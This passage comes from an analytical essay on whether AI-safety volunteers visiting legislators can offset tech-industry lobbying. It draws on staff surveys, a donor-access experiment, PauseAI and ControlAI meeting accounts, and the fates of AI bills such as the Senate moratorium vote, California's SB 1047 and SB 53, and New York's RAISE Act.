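Half the public is a large share, and AI ranks slightly above unemployment, but this question was about the economy. Someone who is very concerned about AI and jobs may never have thought about losing control of AI. The AP-NORC poll is closer to the volunteers' subject. About 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, though about as many said the same of protecting workers, and respondents didn't have to choose between the two.

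Voting is a better test of priorities. Exit polls found that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of midterm voters but not the most important issue, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Wiblin guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth biggest cause of the voters' backlash. 80,000 Hours concedes that although most people already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, the issue "isn't yet extremely important to them".

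Complaints about data centres can make constituents' views on AI harder to interpret. Roy told a conference in Washington that his constituents complain about data centres' water use and noise and also ask what AI will mean for their children, CBS News reported. A staffer could record all of these concerns as "AI" and conclude that the district wants fewer data centres. 80,000 Hours therefore advises people who fear extinction to say so directly, so that offices don't group them with people who have other concerns.

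About three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, so a volunteer in a safe Republican seat speaks for a smaller share of the voters her member worries about. But national polls don't show what voters in a particular district think, and few House offices can afford regular polls of their own, so an office can still learn something from a volunteer's visit.

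### How well staff know their districts

The example began with a staffer who put the chance that voters cared at 10 percent. Real staffers can be badly wrong about their constituents. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) surveyed chiefs of staff and legislative directors in August 2016. They asked them to estimate what percentage of their constituents agreed with each of five policies, on gun sales, carbon emissions, the Affordable Care Act, infrastructure and the minimum wage, and compared the answers with estimates of local opinion from large national surveys.

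Staffers' estimates were inaccurate on all five issues. Ninety-one percent of staffers underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, and 78 percent underestimated support for limits on carbon emissions. Every Democratic staffer underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, and nearly every Republican overestimated it. The researchers call this egocentric bias, the tendency to assume that others agree with you. The sample was small, with 101 staffers from 91 offices, and the response rate was under 10 percent. However, the offices resembled Congress as a whole, except that more of them were Democratic.

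Over 80 percent of the same staffers said that constituents' opinions or communications were extremely or very important to the advice they gave. This is encouraging for volunteers, because the staffers seemed to want to know what voters thought. But staffers who expected a close election generally knew their constituents no better than those in safe seats, and experience in Congress didn't help either. If needing votes made offices listen closely, staffers facing close elections should have known their constituents best.

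Staffers who relied more on business and conservative groups than on liberal groups with mass memberships had a less accurate picture of their constituents' opinions. The cause could run either way, since staffers may seek out groups that share their views. The researchers also couldn't separate the effect of business groups from that of conservative ones, because most of the business groups in the survey were conservative. None of the five issues concerned technology, so we don't know how far staff misjudge opinion on AI. If the pattern holds for AI, offices that hear mostly from AI companies will underestimate support for AI rules, and a few visits from constituents could correct them.

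### When employees write in

The researchers also ran an experiment that bears directly on whether companies can gain the credibility that constituents have. They asked staffers to imagine that their office had received letters about a bill. They randomly told each staffer that the writers were constituents, members of a nonprofit citizens' group, or employees of a large company based in the constituency. They also varied the number of letters (2, 20 or 200), whether the letters supported the bill, and whether the wording was similar.

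Sixty-two percent of staffers thought the employees' letters were very or somewhat representative of constituents' opinions, compared with 34 percent for letters from ordinary constituents and 29 percent for letters from members of the citizens' group. Over a third thought the group members' letters were "not at all representative", compared with about 10 percent for ordinary constituents' letters.

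This weakens the premise. The company's employees are constituents too, and staffers took them more seriously because of their employer's name. Staffers seem to have taken a volunteer from an advocacy group less seriously because of the group's name.

These results call for caution because each group contained only 17 to 36 staffers, so any one of the percentages could be off by 15 points or more. The researchers also hadn't registered their hypotheses in advance. Employees' lead over ordinary constituents was too small to distinguish from chance when staffers were asked how likely they were to mention the letters to their boss and how much the letters would affect their advice. The letters were also imaginary, and a person who visits the office is harder to dismiss as a name on a group's list.

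The researchers suggest that staffers may think employees know more about issues that affect their firms. Staffers from areas of high unemployment were especially likely to think employees' letters representative, so concern about jobs may be part of the reason. AI labs can probably use this less than a car manufacturer could, because their staff are concentrated in a few cities, though larger technology companies have employees in more places. Volunteers could also write as workers in an affected industry. Truck drivers who write about self-driving trucks might look more representative to a staffer than members of PauseAI US, though the drivers might ask for something different.

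A second experiment in the same survey tested whether campaign donors influence staffers, since some may not admit it. The researchers gave half the sample a list of four kinds of people and the other half the same list plus "a group that provided campaign contributions to my Member". Staffers reported only how many of these had given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year, not which ones. The average was 2.84 for the short list and 3.30 for the long one, which implies that about 45 percent of staffers had changed their thinking after talking to a donor. The standard error was 27 points, so the true share could be close to zero or more than 90 percent.

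Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues, in *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*, found from interviews and a survey of staff that offices ask stakeholders for their opinions, as well as hearing from people who contact them. Stakeholders whom an office asks don't need to prove that they cared enough to make contact. A volunteer whom a staffer phones for a view on an AI bill is in a position closer to a lobbyist's, and she is more likely to get that call if the staffer already knows her.

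### Letters written by machines

Language models have made it much easier to write to a legislator. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators would notice that a model had written to them. They had undergraduates write advocacy letters from the left and the right on six issues, including guns, health care and taxes, and used these letters to train GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to write more. According to The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*, they sent about 32,000 emails to over 7,000 state legislators, half written by students and half by the model.

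Legislators replied to human-written and machine-written emails at almost the same rate, according to Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. The difference was 2 percent overall, and there was none on three of the six issues. A reply doesn't prove that anyone found the email persuasive or even read it closely. But if offices had recognised the machine-written emails, they would presumably have ignored more of them, and models have improved greatly since GPT-3.

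Suppose a flood of emails about AI once had a 0.6 chance of arriving if many voters cared and a 0.1 chance if few did, the same chances as for the five visitors in the earlier example. Now that anyone with a language model can produce the same flood, suppose the chances are 0.9 and 0.8. Emails that used to raise the staffer's estimate that many voters care from 10 to 40 percent now raise it to 11 percent. Checking that an address is in the district doesn't help much, because it can't show whether the person who lives there wrote the email or cares about the subject.

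A visit is as strong evidence as it was before, since five visitors still raise the estimate to 40 percent. But the office now has fewer other ways to find out what voters care about, so visits should make up more of what it relies on. 80,000 Hours expects calls and visits to stand out more as AI-written messages pile up.

Even this advantage may shrink. Software that finds sympathetic people in each district, writes their briefing notes and books their meetings would make visits easier to organise where few voters care, moving the staffer closer to the 12 percent case. Visitors can also prepare with a chatbot, so a fluent answer about AI training is weaker evidence of knowledge than it was a few years ago, though they still have to spend the day there in person.

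### Does contact change votes?

Constituents' credibility can offset lobbying only if it changes legislators' decisions, and two field experiments suggest that it can. *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (Bergan, 2009) found that an email campaign to randomly chosen New Hampshire legislators substantially increased support for a smoke-free workplace bill. *Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015) reported a similar experiment with constituents' phone calls about a Michigan anti-bullying bill, in which legislators who received the calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. At that rate, calls to 20 undecided legislators would gain two or three votes, enough to decide a close vote but not to rescue a bill that is far behind. Both were state bills with a much lower profile than AI regulation, so the effect could be much smaller on a member of Congress who is already hearing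 from both sides.

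## How legislative offices receive volunteers and professionals on AI bills

The experiments in New Hampshire and Michigan measured how legislators voted after constituents contacted them, but not what happened inside their offices. Congressional offices are hard to observe because they don't have to publish visitor lists and the Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to them. Researchers have mostly had to ask the staff, although one field experiment tested who gets a meeting and with whom.

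### From request to meeting

A request to see a member of Congress usually goes to the scheduler, a staffer who keeps the member's calendar and recommends which meetings to accept. Constituents have an advantage at this stage. According to Roll Call's *Report Outlines Constituent Meeting Do's and Don'ts* (2014), one House scheduler told the Congressional Management Foundation (CMF), a nonprofit that trains congressional staff, that having a constituent in the group was the "number one factor" in scheduling a meeting. Schedulers also complained to CMF about groups that promise a constituent who then doesn't come. CMF warned that groups have ruined their reputations with members this way, according to Associations Now (2014).

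Congressional offices have few meeting slots. *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (Fitch, Goldschmidt and Cooper, 2017), CMF's main report on the subject, says that members commonly meet four to eight constituent groups a day when Congress is in session. A House office has about 15 staff, of whom eight or nine work in Washington, and a Senate office has about 35, according to slides the environmental group WWF used to prepare volunteers for meetings. Noveck (2025) testified to a House committee that Congress has too few staff and too little time to do its job. Most visitors therefore see a legislative assistant, who covers several subjects, for half an hour or less.

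Before a meeting, legislative staff usually research the issue and sometimes write the member a memo, and they would like visitors to help with this. In a 2014 CMF survey of about 77 policy staffers, 79 percent said it was very helpful to get the specific request before the meeting, and 78 percent said the same of facts about the request's impact on the district. Handouts that volunteers leave behind are less useful. Only about one in three of the 49 House chiefs of staff who answered a 2012 survey found them helpful, partly because they tend to be long policy papers that the office could have found online.

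People outside the office don't see the staffer's notes, which probably list the request, the bill number and the visitors' names. One House legislative director told the Congressional Management Foundation (CMF) that the office records comments made by phone or through its website and shares the data with the whole staff. A visit might end up in a similar tally, in a memo to the member, or nowhere. If the staffer does recommend a co-sponsorship, constituents are only part of the reason. In a survey that CMF presented to WWF volunteers, 33 percent of staff gave high importance to the position of the state's other members and 21 percent to that of their party's leaders.

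A company lobbyist who has worked with a legislative assistant before can often skip the scheduler and email him directly, and she knows which week the committee will amend the bill. Fitch and colleagues found that staff welcome detailed, unbiased policy analysis from lobbyists but prefer that constituents send a single page on local effects. The lobbyist can send draft text the afternoon of the meeting and return the following week. A volunteer who follows PauseAI's guide would ask for a second meeting a month or more after the first.

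A count of the meetings each side gets with the same office on the same bill would be useful, but lobbying disclosure reports don't provide one because they name the chambers and agencies a lobbyist contacted, not the individual offices.

### What staff say about their visitors

The Congressional Management Foundation (CMF) has asked congressional staff several times how much influence various kinds of contact with the Washington office might have on a member who hasn't reached a firm decision on an issue. The table gives the answers for visits. The 2010 figures come from CMF's *Congressional Staff Believe Constituents Are More Influential Than Lobbyists* and from a slide shown by NADO (2014), an association of regional development organisations. The 2015 figures come from Fitch and colleagues and the slides for WWF.

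| | 2010 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Staffers surveyed | 260 | about 190 |
| Constituent visits have "a lot" of influence | 46% | 54% |
| Lobbyist visits have "a lot" of influence | 8% | 7% |
| Constituent visits have "some" or "a lot" | 97% | 94% |
| Lobbyist visits have "some" or "a lot" | 82% | 83% |

Advocacy groups usually quote the percentages in the 90s, as in the survey that AGU cites to encourage scientists. Those figures are the least informative, because more than 80 percent of staff said the same about lobbyists. The gap in the share of staff who answered "a lot" is much larger, and it appeared in both surveys.

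Staff are rating themselves here, which is a serious weakness. Someone who works for an elected official has good reason to say that voters matter more than lobbyists, and may sincerely believe it. Similar staff badly misjudged their constituents' opinions in the survey by Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues. CMF also has an interest in the result because it sells training to advocacy groups, and an association of trade association executives helped pay for the 2017 report.

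Even if the answers are accurate, they compare kinds of visits without accounting for how many of each there are. Suppose a constituent's visit has five times the influence of a lobbyist's. An office that sees AI volunteers once a year and AI lobbyists every month would still get more than twice as much influence from the lobbyists.

Contact from "constituents' representatives" scored as high as visits from constituents in 2015 and almost as high in 2010. The phrase could cover the head of a local food bank or a trade association with members in the district. Companies can also involve constituents in their lobbying. The WWF slides quote a Republican senator who for years had told paid lobbyists to spend their time getting his constituents to write to him.

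Fitch and colleagues call lobbyists essential for understanding the legislative process and argue that only citizens can explain what a policy does to them personally. They don't claim that volunteers can replace professionals. They left campaign contributions out of their surveys because most of the staff they questioned don't work on campaigns and, in their experience, donors rarely come up in policy meetings.

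### The same visitors, described as donors

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes a field experiment that tested whether donors make a difference. Kalla and Broockman worked with CREDO Action, a liberal group with about 3.5 million members, which was trying to win support for a bill to ban a chemical. The sample was 191 House members of one party who had not co-sponsored the bill. In each of their districts, the group found about a dozen of its own members who had given money to political campaigns and were willing to attend a meeting.

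The researchers sorted the offices into groups of three similar ones, using the legislators' ideology, environmental voting record and years in Congress, among other things. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action emailed every scheduler to ask for a 30-minute meeting. The emails were identical except for a few words. In each group, one office chosen at random read that the visitors were "local campaign donors", and the other two read that they were "local constituents". CREDO Action didn't claim in the email that anyone had given to that particular member. If an office didn't reply, CREDO Action sent one more email and then stopped.

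The table shows the most senior person each office offered.

| Who would attend | Described as constituents (127 offices) | Described as donors (64 offices) |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff | 0% | 4.7% |
| Legislative director or deputy chief of staff | 3.1% | 6.2% |
| Legislative assistant or district director | 25.2% | 18.8% |
| Other district staffer | 12.6% | 10.9% |
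| No meeting | 56.7% | 51.6% |

Donors met the member or the chief of staff in eight of 64 offices, while constituents did in three of 127. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. The difference in meetings with members alone is less certain (p = 0.07), and donors were not clearly more likely to get any meeting at all. The article's text misstates the table's figures on this last point, giving the shares that got no meeting as the shares that got one.

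Mentioning donations barely changed whether the visitors got a meeting, but it made them more than three times as likely to meet someone senior. Seniority matters most to a volunteer when the office doesn't yet care about AI, because a chief of staff can change what the office works on and a legislative assistant usually can't. If the office already agrees with her, the legislative assistant may be the right person to meet, since he would do the work on the bill. She could also end up with a junior district staffer who has no say in policy, as about one in eight of the constituent groups did.

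The experiment did not test paid lobbyists, since all the visitors were constituents who had donated. It also does not show why offices preferred donors. The offices may have hoped for contributions, or assumed that donors knew more or cared more. Kalla and Broockman think the effect would probably be at least as large for people who hand cheques to the legislator in person. AI executives and investors who finance super PACs are even better known, so senior staffers would probably know who they are without being told in an email.

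The researchers also looked for an effect on policy and found nothing they could interpret. Nine legislators co-sponsored the bill during the study, at the same rate in both groups, and several of them had never answered the request for a meeting.

PauseAI promises in its guide that a persistent enough volunteer will get a meeting. The experiment doesn't contradict this, because CREDO Action gave up after two emails and made no phone calls. But it does suggest that a constituent who makes a polite request through an advocacy group has slightly less than an even chance of getting a meeting and about a 1 in 40 chance of meeting the member.

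### Easier access in the states

Meeting the legislator is much more likely in some state capitals. New Hampshire's 400 state representatives earn $100 a year and have no personal staff. Each represents about 3,500 people, compared with about 760,000 for a member of the US House. New Hampshire also holds a public hearing on every bill, where anyone may speak, while congressional committees normally hear only the witnesses they invite. An email to a New Hampshire legislator probably reaches the legislator herself, which may help explain why the email campaign for the smoke-free workplace bill worked.

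In California, by contrast, each of the 40 state senators represents almost a million people, more than a member of Congress does, and has a staff to filter requests. California has also passed more important AI law than most states, so volunteers often have the easiest access in states with less important bills. Having fewer staff also helps the industry, because a legislator with nobody to research a bill depends more on a lobbyist who offers to do it.

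Fitch and colleagues describe two state campaigns by people CMF had trained. In Arizona, a food bank's government relations manager travelled more than 2,000 miles to hold workshops, recruited 1,000 advocates and helped persuade the legislature to double a tax credit for donations. In California, food banks won an extra $2 million for locally grown food. A supervisor at one food bank, whose local legislators were mostly conservative, talked about what the money would do for farmers and manufacturers in the area.

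Both success stories come from the organisation that did the training, and neither mentions an organised opponent, whereas an AI bill in Sacramento has several. The two cases are more useful as evidence of method. In both, a paid employee decided what to ask for and coordinated the volunteers, and in California the argument was about the legislators' own districts.

### PauseCon's meetings in Congress

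The most detailed account of volunteers lobbying Congress on AI comes from the PauseCon participant who recalled De Simone's bookings for at least sixty people. He is a sympathetic source, since he works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, and he came home from PauseCon wanting more events like it. He attended in a personal capacity.

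The volunteers first attended a lobbying workshop. Besides its main requests, PauseAI US wanted the foreign affairs committees to hold a hearing on extinction risk and a possible treaty. It also wanted members of the Senate Commerce Committee, where the AI Risk Evaluation Act had stalled, to push for a floor vote.

Over two days the participant went to five offices. At the office of Representative Robert Menendez of New Jersey, he let a constituent lead because he himself lived in another district. Several New Jersey volunteers then dropped in on Senator Cory Booker's office, found nobody free and left with a contact for later. The next day a group met one of Senator Andy Kim's staffers, and the participant went alone to the office of his own representative, Donald Norcross. A staffer there had asked to move the meeting earlier, and two staffers came. He hoped this meant they were intrigued,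 though the second staffer may just have been available.

Staffers asked sensible questions. One wanted to know how soon he expected dangerous AI, and he cited the forecasts in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. Another asked how PauseAI dealt with the AI labs. Officially, the group doesn't, but he described conversations he had taken part in or seen. A volunteer without his job would have had less to say. He found it hard to judge how the meetings had gone, because part of a staffer's job is to be friendly and make visitors feel heard.

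His favourite meeting may have been the last, at the office of Representative Veronica Escobar of El Paso. Escobar had agreed to attend but was held up by a vote and could only say hello. He explained the technology to her staff while De Simone presented the policy, a pairing he recommends. De Simone was there on behalf of a constituent who couldn't come. Both visitors work on AI risk, but neither could vote in Escobar's district. Good preparation may have mattered more than being a constituent, though a scheduler who had given the slot to a constituent might have minded.

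All the offices he visited belonged to Democrats, who had little control over committees in April 2026, so the requests for hearings were of limited use. In December 2026 AP reported that Democrats were about to take control of Congress, so an office that met volunteers in the spring may be worth a second visit.

PauseCon was small compared with established lobby days. APS News' *At APS' Congressional Visits Day, small moments lead to big breakthroughs* (2026) describes how the American Physical Society, the physicists' professional body, sent more than 120 members in 25 teams to over 130 meetings on February 4, 2026. The society's government affairs staff trained them beforehand, and they carried folders that included voting records and staff biographies. Their task was easier because they were asking mainly for science funding, which Congress already supported.

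### ControlAI's paid briefers

ControlAI sends its own employees to brief legislators. By March 2026 it had briefed more than 90 congressional offices, about one in six. Its US total, which it now puts at over 100, counts members of Congress and staff together, so it doesn't show how often a member attended.

ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* counts 140 first briefings in Britain, usually given by two employees. The parliamentarian attended 126 of them, or 90 percent. In the CREDO Action experiment, members of Congress agreed to attend three of the 55 meetings that their offices gave to people described as constituents. Parliament and Congress work differently, and British legislators have far fewer staff to send in their place, so employing professionals explains at most part of the gap.

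About 35 percent of the 140 briefings were with members of the House of Lords, who are unelected and have no constituents. ControlAI must have won those meetings without help from voters, probably through persistence and an interesting subject. By one estimate, around three employees worked directly on the British campaign, and 48.5 percent of the politicians who hadn't already supported it signed its statement after a meeting. More than 10,000 emails produced only five to ten signatures. Signing a statement, however, commits a politician to much less than voting for a law that technology companies oppose.

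Staffers rarely talk publicly about the people who lobby them on AI. One secondhand account comes from Connor Leahy, ControlAI's US director, who spoke at the PauseCon workshop. A staffer known for rudeness had asked him whether he was one of "the idiots who want China to win". Leahy answered that it would obviously be stupid for America to pause alone, and that he wanted a negotiated agreement like those of the Cold War. The staffer reportedly replied "huh". Companies' lobbyists also face distrust, as Representative Roy's remark about self-interested AI executives showed, but nobody has measured which group staff distrust more.

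### How a visit goes wrong

Volunteers can waste a meeting by not asking for anything. In CMF's 2015 survey, 88 percent of staff said that a specific request makes constituents' messages more helpful, but only 59 percent said that messages frequently contain one. A request can also be too vague. PauseAI's guide suggests that a volunteer without a bill to support might ask the member to make AI safety a priority and talk to colleagues about it. A staffer can readily agree to that, but the volunteer can't easily check whether the member did it. If she asks the member to co-sponsor a numbered bill, she can look up whether the member did.

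A volunteer may ask the wrong office for help with a bill. A member who isn't on the relevant committee can co-sponsor a bill but can't amend it in committee or vote to send it to the floor. PauseAI's guide tells volunteers to check committee assignments and lists six relevant committees, but it leaves out the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which wrote the House's 2025 proposal to pre-empt state AI laws. A volunteer who relied on that list could meet with an Energy and Commerce member without mentioning the committee.

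A more basic problem for AI safety groups is that staff want to know how a bill would affect their district. In the 2015 survey, 91 percent said that information about a bill's local impact would be helpful, but only 9 percent said they received it frequently. Food banks can report how many meals they serve in a district, whereas a warning about human extinction is the same everywhere. PauseAI addresses this in its guide with a personal story, such as a parent's fear for her child. That would satisfy the 79 percent of staff who want personal stories, though it won't help a staffer explain to his boss why the bill matters to their district.

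Volunteers can also easily get facts wrong. Alon Torres, a volunteer, published the papers he had prepared for meetings in Washington, which draw on material from ControlAI and PauseAI. *Meeting Cheat Sheet* and *Congressional Briefing Printouts* (Torres, 2026) both attribute some of their advice to "140+ congressional briefings", but those were ControlAI's briefings of British parliamentarians. A volunteer who repeated the phrase would tell a congressional staffer something false about Congress. *Meeting Cheat Sheet* also advises volunteers to answer "experts disagree" by saying that even the lowest estimates of the risk are about 10 percent. Plenty of AI researchers give much lower estimates, and a staffer who has met one will trust the rest of the conversation less. Torres also recommends saying "I don't know" when that is the truth, which is better advice.

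Some visits fail because nobody follows them up. CMF has repeatedly found that offices give more attention to people they already know, and a lobby day only begins that relationship. One organiser at PauseCon described writing to his representative's office for weeks before it became receptive. If each of the sixty people who had meetings made contacts in three offices, following up would take 180 thank-you notes, 180 reminders two weeks later, and 180 requests for another meeting. PauseAI US can remind the volunteers, but they have to do this work in their own time.

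Training helps volunteers perform better. Staff told CMF that 12 percent of the constituents they meet are very prepared, 78 percent somewhat prepared and the rest not prepared. CMF and Feeding America, a network of food banks, then gave 44 food bank representatives more than 40 hours of training over four months. Of about 60 congressional staffers who met them afterwards, 97 percent called them very prepared and 90 percent considered them a trustworthy source on their organisation's issues. However, the trainees already knew the subject, and the staffers gave their ratings soon after the meetings to CMF, which had helped train them. The training was also several times longer than a weekend workshop.

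Volunteers' behavior outside the meeting may also affect how offices receive them. CMF's president warned in Roll Call's *Report Shows ‘Untapped Power’ of Constituent Advocacy* (2017) that Congress doesn't listen to people who yell. PauseAI US combines polite meetings with protest, and Elmore told PauseCon that the group believes in "moralizing, confrontational advocacy". The combination probably did no harm on that occasion, because the workshop taught only polite advocacy and the protest at the Capitol attracted little attention from outsiders.

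### Telling interest from politeness

Staff are polite to nearly everyone, so a pleasant meeting is poor evidence of influence. After a coffee event with Representative Ryan Zinke's office, a physicist on the APS visit overheard two staffers talking excitedly about neutron stars. Their interest doesn't mean Zinke would vote for a bigger science budget. AI is at least as interesting to talk about, so volunteers who warn about it will probably have many lively conversations that lead to nothing.

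Anything that takes up the office's time or commits the member in public is better evidence. The table lists some things an office might do after a visit, ordered by judgement, roughly from the weakest sign to the strongest.

| What the office does | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Thanks the visitors, takes notes and promises to pass the message on | Courtesy |
| Asks good questions or brings a second staffer | Curiosity, perhaps about AI in general |
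| Asks for a source, the text of a bill or an expert's phone number | The staffer expects to use the information |
| Introduces the group to another office | The staffer thinks the visitors won't embarrass him |
| Asks for a second meeting, or phones before a vote | The office wants something from the group |
| Co-sponsors the bill | The member supports it publicly, though this costs little |
| Submits a question for the record (a written question to a hearing witness, published with the answer) | Somebody spent time on the subject, and anyone can check whether the wording resembles what volunteers asked |
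| Offers an amendment or presses the chair for a hearing | The member is spending time and favours on the issue |

By this measure, the best result in the PauseCon account came from a New Jersey group, whose meeting produced possible introductions to at least two more offices. Volunteers can also learn from a meeting by asking, as PauseAI's guide suggests, what else the staffer has seen happening on AI in Congress. A staffer who answers with the names of colleagues and the dates of hearings is already following the subject.

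Even the stronger signs don't prove that the visit made the difference. A member may have planned to co-sponsor all along, as the legislators who backed CREDO Action's bill without answering its emails presumably had. A call from the office is harder to explain by an earlier plan. Fitch and colleagues describe a food bank manager who asked her Twitter followers to contact their representative before a budget vote in 2015. A staffer she knew phoned within hours, annoyed at the pressure. Some months later, before another budget vote, the office contacted her first.

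## What happened to AI bills that both sides lobbied on

An office that phones a volunteer before a vote probably takes her seriously, but volunteers offset industry lobbying only if that attention changes what becomes law. The AI bills of 2024 to 2026 are the best test because technology companies and citizen groups lobbied on the same texts. Nobody can rerun a vote without the lobbying, so this section credits volunteers with an outcome if there is evidence that an office changed course after hearing from them, and if the other known causes would not have been enough to produce the same result.

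Evidence of a change could be a member dropping a position days after the calls begin, or a clause appearing after volunteers ask for it. Ruling out other causes is harder. If governors and callers would each have stopped a bill alone, the callers get no credit under this standard, even though they may have been strong enough to win without help. A case that fails the standard is not proof that the volunteers had an effect, but it doesn't show that they had none. Under a looser standard, every group that sent a letter would get credit, and the companies could claim their own wins just as easily.

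### The Senate's 99–1 vote

In May 2025 House Republicans passed President Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate could pass the bill by simple majority only if each provision affected the budget. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure.

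Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) describes the moratorium on state AI enforcement as the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta. Two of Trump's technology advisers and his commerce secretary also supported it. Legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed it, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*, as did unions, churches and more than 100 consumer and children's advocacy groups.

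Ordinary people took part in large numbers. Demand Progress (2025), an advocacy group that led a coalition of more than 140 organisations, says its campaigns drove more than 100,000 people to warn Congress about reckless AI policies. Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* reports another 60,000, some of whom may be the same people. The contribution of AI safety volunteers looks small by comparison. PauseAI US credits 500 calls with helping to stop pre-emption, which is five per senator if spread evenly.

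After 4 a.m. on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. The margin is misleading because the moratorium had already lost by then, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat opposed the moratorium, four Republican votes were enough to remove it. The outcome depended on a few senators, including Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who changed her position twice in the final days.

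Blackburn, who had been the loudest Republican opponent, agreed with Cruz over the last weekend to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt some state laws, including those on child safety and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. According to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025), advocacy groups quickly pointed to a loophole that they said would leave Tennessee without those protections. Critics objected that states still couldn't enforce a law that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn then abandoned the deal, and on Monday night she and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, proposed striking the whole provision.

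*Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) quotes Cruz as saying the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed. Cruz had an interest in saying this, but Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, who opposed the moratorium, also thought it had looked likely to survive a few hours earlier. Blackburn's withdrawal probably decided the outcome.

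In this case, unlike most, an office changed course after hearing from advocates. But the argument that reached Blackburn was a close reading of a clause by people who read bills for a living. She also had other reasons. She had opposed the moratorium from the start, Nashville's music industry stood to lose a legal protection, a majority of Republican governors wanted the provision removed, and she announced her own run for governor the following month.

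AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) mainly credits conservatives for the ban's defeat. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, went on Steve Bannon's show to urge viewers to call their senators, and he says he texted Trump to advise him to stay neutral. Constituents' calls may well have mattered, but the callers who worried Republican senators most were probably Bannon's audience, not people who fear losing control of AI. Conservative opposition would probably have been enough without the AI safety volunteers. The vote does show that some of the richest companies in the world can lose even with White House advisers on their side.

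### Pre-emption without Congress

Within months, the industry again sought a moratorium on state AI laws, this time in the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes, but lawmakers dropped it there too, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*, a release from Massachusetts state senator Mike Moore.

The White House then acted without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Trump's order of December 11, 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The order also withheld some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considers onerous. The article also reports that in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that existing federal regulation overrides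 laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict.

By then, Colorado had replaced its 2024 act with a weaker law. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the act, and Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The new law is based mostly on giving notice, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says it removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Volunteers had helped defend the states' right to regulate, but opponents of the Colorado act still got part of what the Senate had refused the industry by 99 votes to 1, without a vote in Congress that constituents could call about.

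### California's two bills

California's SB 1047 set off the first big fight over a new AI safety law. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill to require developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down and pay for outside audits, and to let the state attorney general sue them. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Encode co-sponsored it with the Center for AI Safety's political arm and Economic Security Project Action. Hollywood actors and AI lab employees signed letters supporting it.

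California's legislature passed SB 1047 over the industry's objections, so the bill's supporters, including volunteers, had at least as much influence there as the industry did. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, objecting that it regulated models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings. Companies had asked for the veto, but so had some academic researchers and prominent California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. It is therefore unclear whether the industry's lobbying caused the veto, or whether volunteers' efforts caused the legislature to pass the bill.

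SB 1047 is one well-documented case of an office changing a bill's text after hearing from a lobbying organisation, in this case Anthropic. In August 2024 Wiener accepted amendments that met several of the company's objections, including one that limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had happened. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Newsom appointed a group of experts after the veto, and their June 2025 report recommended that the state start with transparency. Wiener based SB 53 on that advice, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The new law left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement, audits and broad liability. Anthropic endorsed the bill before the legislature's final vote.

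Encode co-sponsored this bill too, and its persistence over two years mattered because someone had to bring the subject back. But the bill had changed more than the governor's position. His own experts had laid the groundwork for the text and one of the largest labs supported it, which is enough to explain why he signed it. By September 2026, after a summer of AI incidents, Newsom had signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which cover audits and independent safety assessments, according to IAPP. Two years earlier, he had rejected audits as part of SB 1047.

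### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. As passed, it barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology trade groups and investors opposed it. In December a group of parents wrote to Governor Kathy Hochul asking her to sign the bill without changes.

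Hochul signed the bill that month, but only after the legislature's leaders agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York still got a law that the industry had opposed, but Hochul went against the parents on the clauses they had specifically asked her to keep. They therefore only partly offset the industry's lobbying on the provisions that mattered most to them. Lobbying may not be the only explanation for the changes, since Hochul could also argue that two large states should have matching rules.

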